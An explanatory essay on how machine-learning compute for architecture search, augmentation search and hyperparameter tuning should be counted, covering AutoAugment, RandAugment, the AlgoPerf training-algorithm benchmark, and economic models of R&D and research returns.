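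Interpolating between B0 and B1 suggests that an EfficientNet would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations to reach 78.1%. This saves only 2 × 10¹⁷ operations per run, so the search breaks even after roughly 450 runs, compared with about 36 when ResNet-50 keeps its original recipe. The estimate of 450 runs is very sensitive to small errors because it depends on the difference between two similar quantities.

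EfficientNet-B0 may not save any GPU time in training. ResNet-50 with A3 takes 60 V100 GPU-hours, while 300 epochs of EfficientNet-B0 with A2 take 220. A short recipe tuned for EfficientNet might restore part of its lead, but A3 doesn't, since B0 reaches only 73.0% with it. EfficientNet-B0 also keeps its advantage in inference.

### AutoAugment and the methods that replaced it

Augmentation is one part of the recipe that researchers have searched for automatically. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018), in *AutoAugment*, used the same kind of controller as NASNet. A policy in their search space has five pairs of operations, such as rotating the image or changing its contrast. Each operation has a type, a strength and a probability, with 16, 10 and 11 options:

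(16 × 10 × 11)¹⁰ ≈ 2.9 × 10³² policies

The controller proposed about 15,000 policies for each dataset. The program scored each ImageNet policy by training a small network for 200 epochs on a proxy task of 6,000 images from 120 categories. The final policy combined the five best policies.

AutoAugment's ImageNet search took 15,000 P100 GPU-hours, or about an hour per policy. At 33% utilisation, that is 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, nearly twice as many as EfficientNet's architecture search. EfficientNet's published recipe uses AutoAugment, so its accuracy depends on both searches. Counting the whole augmentation search towards EfficientNet would nearly triple its total, though many other networks have also used AutoAugment.

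*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) reduced the choice to two numbers, N and M. For each image, it picks N of 14 operations at random and applies them all at strength M. A grid search over N and M replaces the controller. *TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) removed both numbers by applying one random operation at a random strength.

| Method | Possible policies | Trials for ImageNet | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B7 |
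|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 1 | none | 76.3% | 84.0% |
| AutoAugment | about 10³² | 15,000 small ones | 77.6% | 84.4% |
| RandAugment | about 10² | up to 18 full runs for ResNet-50, 4 for B7 | 77.6% | 85.0% |
| TrivialAugment | 1 | none | 78.1% | – |

The 76.3% for standard augmentation came from the original ResNet paper, whereas the AutoAugment network was trained for 270 epochs. When Müller and Hutter used the same 270-epoch setup with standard augmentation, it reached 77.2%. So about 0.9 points of AutoAugment's apparent 1.3-point gain came from the rest of the recipe. The remaining 0.4 points are barely more than the 0.3-point uncertainty in the retrained baseline.

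The search did find something on CIFAR-10, where its policy gave an error of 2.6% and random policies from the same space averaged 3.1%. But 3.1% is also what the network achieved with cutout, a much simpler alteration, and no searched policy. Later methods matched AutoAugment without its search, so most of those 15,000 GPU-hours now look unnecessary, at least for image classification. (TrivialAugment needs tuning for object detection.)

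How much compute RandAugment saves over AutoAugment depends on the dataset. For CIFAR, *FreeAugment* (2024) lists 5,000 GPU-hours for AutoAugment and 33 for RandAugment, on different chips. For ImageNet, RandAugment saves much less, or even uses more, because its trials use the real network and dataset. Cubuk and colleagues tried six strengths and three values of N on ResNet-50, at 180 epochs per run. If they ran all 18 combinations, that took 1.0 × 10²⁰ operations, more than half of AutoAugment's total. The four strengths they tried on EfficientNet-B7 took about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, more than twice AutoAugment's total.

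Full-size trials made sense because a search on a small network and a few thousand images will tend to choose alterations that are too weak for a big network. The best strength was 9 for ResNet-50 and 17 for the larger EfficientNet-B5, and in tests on CIFAR-10 it rose with both the size of the network and the number of training images.

### Tuning once and tuning every time

AutoAugment and RandAugment differ in who has to run the trials. Google searched for AutoAugment's ImageNet policy once and published it, so anyone can now use it without repeating the search. RandAugment, as applied in its original paper, needs new trials for each network and dataset.

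For a published recipe, the amortised compute per run is F + T/n, where F is the final run's compute, T is the tuning compute and n is the number of runs that share it. If people tune again for each run, the compute per run is k × F, where k is the number of full-length trials, including the one that becomes the final run. This amount doesn't fall as more people use the method, so there is no break-even number of the usual kind. Suppose a new method halves the final run's compute but needs five trials on every dataset, while the old method works with published settings. The new method uses 2.5 times as much compute per dataset, however many people use it, but an estimate based on final runs would show a twofold gain.

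Conversely, TrivialAugment removes repeated trials without making the final run any shorter, so such an estimate wouldn't include that benefit. In Müller and Hutter's CIFAR-10 test, trying all 90 settings of RandAugment and then training with the best took 91 runs and gave 96.4% accuracy, while TrivialAugment gave 96.6% in one run.

Most tuning falls between these extremes. Cubuk and colleagues list zero GPU-hours of search for Stanford Cars, a dataset of car photographs, because they reused the policy from ImageNet. That policy cut the error from 6.4% to 5.2%. They still tuned the learning rate and weight decay for that dataset, and the zero doesn't include those trials. Once someone has tuned a network for a dataset, they can retrain it there without tuning again, so the factor k applies to each new combination of network and dataset, not to every run.

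Some papers from 2026 report enough detail to estimate k. For its ResNet-50 experiments on ImageNet, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a sweep of eight learning rates from 0.001 to 1.0. The standard value of 0.1 worked well, so the sweep did not change the setting. Each final run lasted 20 epochs and took 15 hours on one GPU. If each trial was as long as a final run, the sweep took 120 GPU-hours.

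Medical images can need more trials. *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026) reports using 50 trials for each medical dataset and 30 for a non-medical one to tune the learning rate, augmentation strength, number of epochs and several other settings. Each trial is short because the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, but k is still between 30 and 50.

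Inconsistent reporting can also make a recipe harder to reuse. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* uses slightly adjusted settings from the Swin Transformer, another image network, for its 100-epoch runs on a 100-category version of ImageNet. Its table gives the learning rate as 0.005, but its text gives 0.0005. Anyone repeating those runs would probably have to try both.

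## AlgoPerf, a benchmark that counts tuning

When people have to retune a method for each new problem, an estimate based on final runs leaves out some of the compute they each use. AlgoPerf, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is meant to include it. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) treat the procedure for choosing a method's settings as part of the method. The benchmark keeps the network fixed and compares training algorithms, which cover the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, the strength of regularisation and the order of the training data.

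### Earlier evidence that rankings depend on tuning

Researchers had disagreed for years about which optimiser was best, partly because they tuned optimisers differently. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) repeated an earlier comparison in which Adam and RMSProp had done worse than two simpler optimisers. The original comparison tuned only the initial learning rate. When Choi and colleagues also tuned momentum and a small constant in the update rule, all four optimisers reached nearly the same error. Tuning the learning-rate schedule instead also closed the gap.

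Both the number of trials and the choice of settings to tune matter. In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, Sivaprasad, Mai and colleagues (2019) define an optimiser as an update rule together with a probability distribution over its settings. They trained networks with many random settings on nine tasks, then simulated a search of B trials by drawing B of the results and keeping the best. Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most reliable choice, even with many trials, but tuning additional settings became more useful as the number of trials grew.

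*How much progress have we made in neural network training?* (2020) proposes measuring the user's total time, including tuning. Random search can exaggerate how sensitive an optimiser is to its settings, so the paper replaces it with Hyperband, which gives many settings a short trial and continues only the better ones. A bad setting therefore uses much less compute than a full run.

### Workloads, targets and scores

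AlgoPerf began with eight workloads, each a fixed combination of dataset, network and target. They include speech recognition, translation and the reconstruction of medical scans. Two use ImageNet. On a machine with eight V100 GPUs, ResNet-50 has to reach 77.4% top-1 accuracy within 17.5 hours, and a small vision transformer has to reach 77.3% within 21.5 hours.

To set the targets, Dahl and colleagues tuned four optimisers on every workload, with 200 trials each. A trial got three-quarters of the time that submissions would later have. They retrained the best setting 20 times and took the median result as the target. For ResNet-50, each trial lasted about 112 epochs, so the trials used roughly:

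4 × 200 × 112 epochs × 1.28 × 10⁶ images × 4.1 × 10⁹ multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 2.8 × 10²¹ operations

That is about as much compute as the Evolved Transformer's search used, just to decide what accuracy to ask of one hand-designed network.

The ranking of optimisers in these trials also depended on the tuning budget. With 200 trials, two older momentum-based optimisers, Heavy Ball and Nesterov, gave the best result on three of the eight workloads, including ResNet-50. With 20 trials from narrower ranges, neither reliably reached any target, while NAdamW, a variant of Adam, reached seven. When Dahl and colleagues replaced the ranges with lists of 20 settings that had done well in the larger search, both older optimisers reached some targets again.

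A submission's score depends on how long it takes to reach each target. On each workload it earns:

(4 − its time / fastest time) / 3

On each workload, the fastest submission scores 1, a submission that takes twice as long scores two-thirds, and a submission that takes at least four times as long or misses the target scores 0. The final score is the average over all workloads. In the first competition, a submission also had to train slightly altered versions of most workloads, which discouraged methods that worked only on the published versions.

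Like the 44-fold efficiency estimate, AlgoPerf measures training to a fixed threshold, but all entrants tune for speed. Dahl and colleagues show why the tuning goal matters by training ResNet-50 with the same optimiser settings but two learning-rate schedules, one 25% longer than the other. The longer run lowered the median error only from 22.7% to 22.6%. A researcher who wants the best published accuracy would probably accept the extra time, so a later method tuned for speed can look more efficient than it is.

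### Two sets of tuning rules

Under the external-tuning rules, submitters must declare a single range or short list of settings for all workloads. The organisers try five settings on each workload and count only the time of the fastest. They repeat this five times with different random seeds and take the median. The original plan allowed 20 settings per repetition.

The self-tuning rules allow no tuning outside the timed run. A submission can use the same hyperparameters on every workload or try several settings during the run, but time spent trying them counts as training time. In the first competition, self-tuning submissions had three times as long to finish as those under the external-tuning rules.

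External tuning therefore limits the number of trials without adding up their compute. Four slow trials don't hurt the score if the fifth is fast. The limit still pressures submitters to choose a good range. Dahl and colleagues tested AdamW, another variant of Adam, with two ranges, one entirely inside the other. In simulated searches of 20 trials, the vision transformer's median error was 22.0% with the narrow range and 23.6% with the broad one. The target was 22.7%, so AdamW would typically reach it only with the narrow range.

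### Results of the first competition

In *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) report that Distributed Shampoo won under external tuning. This optimiser accounts for how weights in a layer interact, whereas Adam scales each weight's update separately. On average it needed 28% less time than the NAdamW baseline. The average treats a missed target as reached just after the time limit, so the two methods tie on ResNet-50, where both missed the target. Excluding ResNet-50 raises the saving to about 31%.

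Schedule-Free AdamW, which replaces the usual learning-rate schedule with a form of weight averaging, won under self-tuning. It was the only submission to beat the self-tuning baseline, taking 8% less time. On the seven workloads that both it and the externally tuned baseline could train, it took 10% less time than that baseline and used one machine instead of five. Distributed Shampoo took 24% less time than Schedule-Free AdamW.

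The vision transformer results show how counting every trial changes the order. Suppose a user starts five settings on five machines and stops them all when the first reaches the target:

| Method | Settings tried | Hours to target | Total machine-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed Shampoo | 5 | 9.3 | 46 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW, externally tuned | 5 | 12.3 | 61 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW, self-tuned | 1 | 14.6 | 15 |
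| NAdamW baseline, externally tuned | 5 | 19.6 | 98 |
| NAdamW baseline, self-tuned | 1 | 20.5 | 20 |

Distributed Shampoo has the shortest wall-clock time, but it uses about three times as many machine-hours as self-tuned Schedule-Free AdamW. If the user trains the same network again with the setting that worked, each later run saves 5.4 hours, and Distributed Shampoo uses fewer machine-hours in total from the seventh run on. For someone who trains each network once, the self-tuned method is the better choice unless finishing early is worth paying for four more machines.

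One self-tuning submission, NAdamW Sequential, tried up to three settings one after another, and all of its trials counted toward its measured time. It took 92% longer on average than the baseline, which used the same update rule with one setting. Under external tuning, only the time for its fastest setting would have counted.

ResNet-50 was by far the harder of the two ImageNet workloads. Ten of the 11 externally tuned methods, counting the baseline, reached the vision transformer's target. Only Generalized Adam reliably reached ResNet-50's target, and it took 97% of the allowed time. Three others, including Distributed Shampoo, reached it in at least one of their five repetitions. No self-tuned method reached it.

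The way the organisers set the target probably explains much of this. Heavy Ball had produced the target error of 22.6% after 200 trials, while AdamW's best error in 200 trials was 23.0%. Generalized Adam's range included both momentum methods like Heavy Ball and variants of Adam, which may be why it succeeded. The target isn't extreme, since a retuned ResNet-50 can reach 78.1% accuracy (21.9% error) in about 100 epochs, but that recipe relies on image alterations that AlgoPerf doesn't let submissions add.

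Scoring the competition took about 49,240 hours on the eight-GPU machine, or 16,400 V100 GPU-days. Externally tuned submissions took an average of 3,469 hours each, and self-tuned ones took 1,847. Dahl and colleagues had estimated that a single submission would take about 23,200 hours with 20 trials, and the organisers cut the number of trials to five mainly to save compute. The tuning budget in the rules therefore reflects the compute the organisers had for testing, and the methods might rank differently for users with more or less compute.

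### The 2026 leaderboard

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, which cover 13 submissions under self-tuning. The benchmark now has a ninth workload, a language model, and runs on four A100 GPUs. The limit for self-tuned methods is now 1.5 times the external-tuning limit, down from three times.

An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first, reaching six of the nine targets but neither of the ImageNet ones. AdEMAMix came second. It adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW, but its submitters set such a long warm-up that the addition hardly took effect, so the submission was essentially well-tuned AdamW.

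None of the 13 submissions reached the target for ResNet-50. Four reached the target for the vision transformer, and all four used the software framework JAX. On the vision transformer, the PyTorch submissions took 1.7 to 1.9 times as long per step as a JAX baseline, although differences in batch size may explain some of that. Measuring time avoids guessing utilisation, but it makes the result depend on the software.

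The rankings also depended on how hard the targets were. Kasimbeg and colleagues made each target 10% easier, which lowered ResNet-50's target accuracy from 77.4% to about 69.7%. A JAX version of Schedule-Free AdamW never reached the original target but reached the easier one in 11% of the allowed time. With every target relaxed, it rose from fifth place to first, and a version of AdEMAMix that used its slow average as intended rose from twelfth to second.

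They also ran 100 settings of four optimisers on all nine workloads. The scores below are the time limit divided by the time to target, averaged over workloads, so a higher score means faster training. Some times are extrapolated from runs that hadn't reached the target.

| Optimiser | Best single setting for all workloads | Best setting for each workload |
|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 |
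| DiLoCo | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| AdEMAMix | 0.58 | 1.40 |

Muon, which adjusts whole matrices of weights together, is clearly best when each workload gets its own setting, but NAdamW is slightly ahead when all workloads share one. DiLoCo, which alternates AdamW steps with occasional larger corrections, is the best choice with five trials or fewer. Only 1% of DiLoCo's settings did very badly across the nine workloads, compared with 70% of NAdamW's.

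That comparison favours DiLoCo, though. Its learning rate range spanned a factor of about three, while NAdamW's spanned a factor of 500. DiLoCo looks easy to tune partly because someone had already narrowed its settings.

### What AlgoPerf leaves uncharged

Neither set of rules counts the compute that submitters use to develop a method or choose its range of settings. Dahl and colleagues allow a default setting from an "expensive offline search" as long as the submission uses it on every workload, but they forbid looking up a separate setting for each workload. They argue that earlier tuning does no harm if the result also works on new problems, because later users don't have to repeat it.

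The compute that AlgoPerf doesn't count can be much larger than the compute it measures. If every trial in the 2026 tests used the full external-tuning time, testing 100 settings on nine workloads would take about 7,400 machine-hours per optimiser. Scoring one self-tuned submission three times takes at most about 330 machine-hours. The version of AdEMAMix that came twelfth took its warm-up from the best setting in those tests, but its score doesn't include the time they took.

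The first competition also had two entries based on an optimiser that is a trained model. Its developer had trained it on small tasks beforehand. Under the rules, entrants are asked for information about that training data, but the compute used for the training isn't counted. Both entries still took more than 2.5 times as long as the baseline.

AlgoPerf also excludes architecture changes, even small ones. In Dahl and colleagues' tests, replacing ResNet-50's activation function (the simple formula that a network applies between layers) with GELU lowered the error from 22.6% to 22.1%, but entrants can't make that change or submit EfficientNet. The initial proposal included a separate benchmark for models, which would have compared new architectures using a few standard training algorithms.

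AlgoPerf therefore charges tuning to the user of a method and leaves the inventor's search uncharged. That is almost the reverse of Schwartz and colleagues' formula, which counts all the experiments behind a published result but none of the tuning that later users have to do. If k is the number of full-length trials a user needs, F the compute for each, S the inventor's search and development, and n the number of new problems to which people apply the method, the compute per problem is:

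k × F + S / n

AlgoPerf helps measure the first term, which is 46 machine-hours for Distributed Shampoo on the vision transformer. If developing the method had taken 7,400 machine-hours, the second term would add 74 machine-hours per problem when spread over 100 problems, and 7.4 when spread over 1,000.

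## Does search belong with compute or with algorithms?

Researchers have counted search and tuning compute in at least five ways, and several studies leave it out. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | What the trials were choosing | Who supplied the compute | Can others reuse the result? | How studies counted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | layers, constants and learning rate, by hand | its developers, once | yes | left out and mostly unrecorded |
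| Zoph and Le's 2016 search | whole networks for CIFAR-10 | Google, once | the method more than the network | OpenAI counted the whole search as one model's training |
| NASNet | cells | Google, once | yes | GPU-days for one successful search |
| EfficientNet-B0 | blocks of layers | Google, once | yes | Hernandez and Brown counted only the final run |
| Evolved Transformer | a translation model's design | Google, once | yes, but the saving depends on the task | Strubell and colleagues charged it to one model, Patterson and colleagues to all later uses |
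| Once-for-All | networks for different devices | its developers, once | yes, weights included | divided by the number of devices |
| ResNet-50 recipes | augmentation, loss and schedule | their developers, once | yes, mainly for similar networks | no total reported |
| RandAugment | two augmentation settings | each user | only on the same network and dataset | left out of final-run estimates |
| AlgoPerf, external tuning | five settings per problem | each user | only on the same problem | time of the fastest trial |

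The accounting depends on whether other people can reuse the result of a search or have to run the trials again, and only a little on whether a person or a program did the searching.

### Search as compute

The case for treating search as compute is that its gains required a great many operations. Krizhevsky's two GPUs would have needed about 58 years to do the arithmetic in Zoph and Le's search and almost three years to do EfficientNet's. Nobody could have found these networks the same way in 2012, however good their search program was. Some of what looks like better design therefore came from having more and faster chips.

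The trouble starts when someone adds search to a calculation that already includes its benefits, as in the earlier example of a 99-unit search. With A for algorithmic efficiency and F for final-run compute, effective compute is:

E = A × F

If a search uses S operations and finds a more efficient design, A goes up. Adding S to F as well gives:

A × (F + S) = E × (1 + S/F)

The result is too high by a factor of 1 + S/F, which is about 91 for a full 350-epoch run of EfficientNet-B0.

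The consistent alternative is to measure efficiency against total compute as well. If the older design needed no experiments, that efficiency is:

A_total = A × F / (F + S)

Multiplying A_total by F + S gives A × F again.

Double counting distorts a trend only if the ratio of S to F changes. If experiments use ten times as much compute as final runs at both ends of a period, double counting makes both levels 11 times too high but doesn't change the growth between them. For AlexNet and EfficientNet, the distortion depends on how much compute Krizhevsky used for tuning, which is unrecorded. If his GPUs ran all year, AlexNet's total compute was about 66 times that of its final run, and double counting would inflate the growth only 1.4-fold. If he used a tenth of that total, double counting would inflate the growth 14-fold.

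Search also differs from ordinary training compute because others can reuse its result. A second laboratory can train EfficientNet-B0 from scratch with F operations, without repeating the search. If search were just more training compute, that laboratory would also need the S operations used for the search.

Tuning that every user has to repeat is different. It belongs in the compute term, with efficiency measured on the same basis.

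Search compute also belongs with hardware in a historical sense. Griliches (1979), in *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth*, distinguishes two meanings of the contribution of research. An accountant asks what an extra dollar of research adds while all other inputs stay fixed, whereas a historian also includes the other investment that the dollar leads to.

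How much credit compute gets also depends on the question. The accounting question is how much a larger final run helps if methods stay the same, while the historical question also counts the better methods that cheaper chips helped people find. To estimate how vision would have developed if chips had stopped improving in 2012, one should attribute much of the benefit of architecture search to hardware. Efficiency estimates such as the 44-fold figure are answers to the accounting question.

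### Search as algorithmic progress

Anyone can copy a design found by search, and any number of laboratories can use it at once. In 1990 Paul Romer built a theory of economic growth on this property of ideas, which machines lack because each can only be in one factory at a time. On this view, EfficientNet's design is algorithmic progress just as batch normalisation is, even though a program found it.

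That is a good argument for putting the design in A, but not for putting S there, because the compute used in a search is a poor guide to how much the search achieved. DARTS roughly matched NASNet with a 200th of the GPU time, and TrivialAugment beat AutoAugment on ResNet-50 with no search. If S measured progress, wasteful searches would count the most, and a search that found nothing would count as much as a successful one of the same size.

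Griliches makes the same point about research spending in general, which he calls "fundamentally an 'input' rather than an 'output' measure". In his example, a company invests 50% more than its predecessor to develop a product that is 10% better, so the stock of useful knowledge has gone up by 10%, not 50%.

Copying is also a weaker test than it looks, because people can copy trained weights too. Someone who downloads EfficientNet-B0 benefits from its final run without supplying F, just as someone who reads the paper benefits from the search without supplying S. If free copying made compute count as algorithmic progress, the training of every published model would count too.

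Efficiency estimates measure how much compute it takes to train a network from scratch, given what people know. That separates the design, which is part of what people know, from the weights, which the training has to produce. The separation isn't always clean. In Once-for-All, the same training run contributes to both, so any split between F and S would be arbitrary.

### Search as an input to research

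The remaining option is to leave search out of both A and F, and to treat experiment compute as something that helps raise A over time.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a model of this kind in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their calibration, the yearly improvement in A depends on the current level of A and on research effort, R, which combines human researchers, experiment compute, and the compute used to run AI systems that help with research. Other models are less explicit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that economists usually take "compute" to mean training compute and sometimes experiment compute, and leaves a full accounting of compute's roles to future work.

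Hernandez and Brown also thought it likely that rising AI investment, as an input to research, had helped sustain the rate of algorithmic progress they observed. Private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018.

Treating S as an input leaves the 44-fold gain at 44. What changes is the estimated return to research, which Cunningham and colleagues calculate as:

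return to research = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

The growth rate of R is an average of the growth rates of its inputs, weighted by each input's share of research spending. These weights assume that a laboratory spends its budget well, so that the last dollar spent on each input brings the same benefit. An input's share of spending then equals the percentage by which R rises when that input grows by 1%. The formula also assumes that A grows at a steady rate.

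Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months, the number of researchers grows by 20% a year, and experiment compute triples every year. In natural logarithms, the yearly growth rates are 0.52, 0.18 and 1.10. If only researchers count as effort, the return to research effort is 0.52 / 0.18, or about 2.9. If compute also counts and makes up half of research spending, effort grows by 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 1.10 = 0.64 a year, and the return falls to 0.52 / 0.64, or about 0.8.

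| Compute's share of research spending | Yearly growth in effort (log) | Return to research |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (researchers only) | 0.18 | 2.9 |
| 25% | 0.41 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 0.87 | 0.6 |

A return of 2.9 means that each doubling of effort eventually brings 2.9 doublings of efficiency. If compute is half of effort, doubling the staff while experiment compute stays flat eventually brings only about 0.4 doublings, so a forecaster who applied the 2.9 figure to hiring would overestimate its effect about sevenfold.

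Including compute lowers the return only if compute has grown faster than the research staff. The two may have grown at similar rates at the leading AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff grew two- to threefold a year and that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. They assume that effort and efficiency both triple each year, which gives a return of 1.

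If staff numbers only doubled each year, the return would be 1.6 with researchers alone and 1.2 with compute as half of spending. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty about A. Another cited estimate puts the growth in language models' efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would roughly double the return.

### Double counting in economics

Economists faced this problem decades ago when they tried to measure how much research contributes to productivity, which is output divided by inputs such as labour and machines. A company's payroll includes researchers, who don't make any of this year's output.

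Suppose a film manufacturer has 100 production workers and 10 researchers. The next year it has 20 researchers and makes 10% more film with the same production staff. Output per production worker rises by 10%, but output per employee rises by only 0.8%, because the second figure counts the new researchers as if they made film. Counting EfficientNet's whole search as part of one training run has the same effect on a larger scale.

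Griliches therefore recommended removing research staff and expenses from the inputs to current production wherever the data allow. Schankerman (1981), in *The effects of double-counting and expensing on the measured returns to R&D*, estimated how much this double-counting matters. When research inputs are also counted as ordinary labour and capital, research's contribution to the remaining productivity growth is only its return above the normal return on those inputs. In postwar US manufacturing, this lowered measured productivity growth by as much as 30%. Treating research as a running cost rather than an investment lowered the estimate further.

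Counting an input twice has opposite effects in productivity accounting and in effective compute. Economists calculate productivity growth by subtracting input growth from output growth, so counting an input twice makes productivity growth look too low. Effective compute starts from a separate measurement of A, so counting S twice makes the product too large.

The 2008 System of National Accounts, the international standard for measuring GDP, now treats research and development (R&D) as investment, like spending on buildings or machines. When a piece of research has no market price, statisticians value it at what it cost, including the cost of unsuccessful work.

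The same logic supports dividing a search's compute among the training runs that use it, and the rule about unsuccessful work supports adding the compute from failed searches to the total.

Research isn't quite like other assets, though. *Productivity Measurement, R&D Assets and Mark-ups in OECD Countries* notes that R&D affects how all the other inputs work together, much as technical change does, and that it often requires upfront spending that can't be recovered. A company that doubles its output may need twice as many machines, but it doesn't need to invent its product again. The study attributes about half of the productivity growth it measured to larger scale. Similarly, a search's amortised compute per training run falls as more people train the network, even if the design doesn't improve further.

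The benefits of research often go to companies other than the one that paid for it. *R&D and Productivity Growth at Industry Level* distinguishes the industry where research takes place from the industry where it raises productivity. Google supplied the compute for most of the large searches in the table, but many of the savings went to others. An account limited to Google could therefore show a net loss of compute on a search that saved compute for the field as a whole.

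### Where the comparison with economics fails

An asset loses value over time, and it is hard to say how fast a searched design does. *Measuring the Returns to R&D* reports that most studies assume a constant rate, usually 15% a year, although the real rate varies and depends on competition. At 15%, the Evolved Transformer would have kept 72% of its value after two years, but by then the much faster Primer had appeared.

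The rate also depends on whether the asset is valued for the company or for society. Griliches notes that when a company's knowledge leaks to competitors, the company loses money but society keeps the knowledge. Google gave up most of its exclusive advantage immediately by publishing EfficientNet's code, while the design went on saving compute for others.

Algorithmic efficiency is in one respect easier to measure than economic productivity. It counts the operations needed to reach a fixed accuracy, and giving a design away doesn't change that number. Official productivity statistics can depend on how an invention is priced. Griliches imagines a better photographic film that costs the same to make as the old one. If the inventor licenses it freely, the price stays at $1 a roll, costs and revenue rise together, and the statistics show no productivity growth, though he puts the true gain at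 about 52-fold. If a patent holder sells the film for $5.01 a roll, the statistics show growth of 250%.

Another difference is that the same chips can do research or production. A more efficient network reduces the compute needed for every later experiment with it, whereas a better film doesn't make the manufacturer's chemists work faster. Progress in A therefore increases what each unit of S can do. But it doesn't necessarily let a laboratory run more experiments at the size of its largest models, because those models usually grow too.

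The most serious difficulty is that the formula E = A × F itself assumes a better method multiplies the value of compute by the same amount at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues think this is wrong for language models, because many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. They cite one estimate that efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the largest.

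They illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

performance = min(A, F) × F

Here better methods help only while A is smaller than F. After that, further research adds nothing until compute increases. Real progress presumably falls between this case and the simple product. Vision has a milder version of this effect, since EfficientNet's training recipe helped the large B4 more than the small B0. In such cases a single value of A can't describe the gain from a search or a round of tuning, because that gain depends on the size of the network.

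### How much compute experiments use now

The totals behind Denain and Wu's shares show how much three language-model companies spent on other R&D compute for each dollar of final runs.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
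| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

Besides search and tuning, the last column includes basic research, generating synthetic training data, and training models that the companies never released.

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents the companies published when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the operations used in final runs and converted them into dollars by assuming a utilisation and a price per GPU-hour, so the shares are uncertain. Final runs made up an estimated 9.6% of OpenAI's spending, but they would make up about 17% of its operations if its experiments kept chips only half as busy as final runs did.

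These ratios are much smaller than the 90 for EfficientNet's search and the 280 for the Evolved Transformer's. Language-model companies probably can't afford dozens of full-size trials, so they have to learn from smaller ones. The comparison is loose because the companies' figures cover a year's work on many models.

If research results spread freely, companies behind the leaders should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, falling to 12.2% without their final runs. That figure is a lower limit because Denain and Wu couldn't also remove the experiments behind Hailuo. Three companies aren't enough to settle the question.

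Estimating the return to research requires data on how experiment compute at these companies has changed over time, and there is still no public series. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish one. They also found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems as research assistants. That share may be changing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

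### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Some of the cases suggest that human effort can reduce the need for experiment compute. Once people had designed good search spaces, even networks picked at random from them did well on CIFAR-10. If that holds generally, a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress less than the size of S suggests.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily compute and research staff can replace each other. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time, so they looked at how far the companies shifted towards compute. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of compute to staff when their relative price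 changes by 1%. A value above 1 means that the two replace each other easily, and a value near 0 means that research needs them in fixed proportions.

Their basic model gives 2.58, so researchers and compute look like good substitutes. Their alternative model assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, so it measures research compute by how many near-full-size training runs that compute could support. The price of each run has risen faster than wages. This model gives −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more large experiments.

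We can't tell from the data which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they set it to a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-full-size experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Denain and Wu, by contrast, estimate that OpenAI spent more than nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs in 2024. The two sources may define training differently, but the gap is large enough to show that outsiders know little about S.

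Even a good count of operations wouldn't fully measure the research input, because some researchers learn more from each experiment than others. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this on eight machine-learning research tasks. An AI model or human expert chose the experiments, and the same coding agent ran them on one GPU, with a limit of 40 GPU-hours. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with GPU time as the best human attempt on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

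A laboratory that chose experiments twice as well could therefore make the same progress with less S. An estimate that counts only operations would leave out this increase in research effort and give a higher return. The 2.3-fold figure applies to experiments run one after another, so it reflects finishing sooner on the same GPU and doesn't show that a laboratory could manage with fewer GPUs. It also excludes the compute the AI model used to choose experiments.
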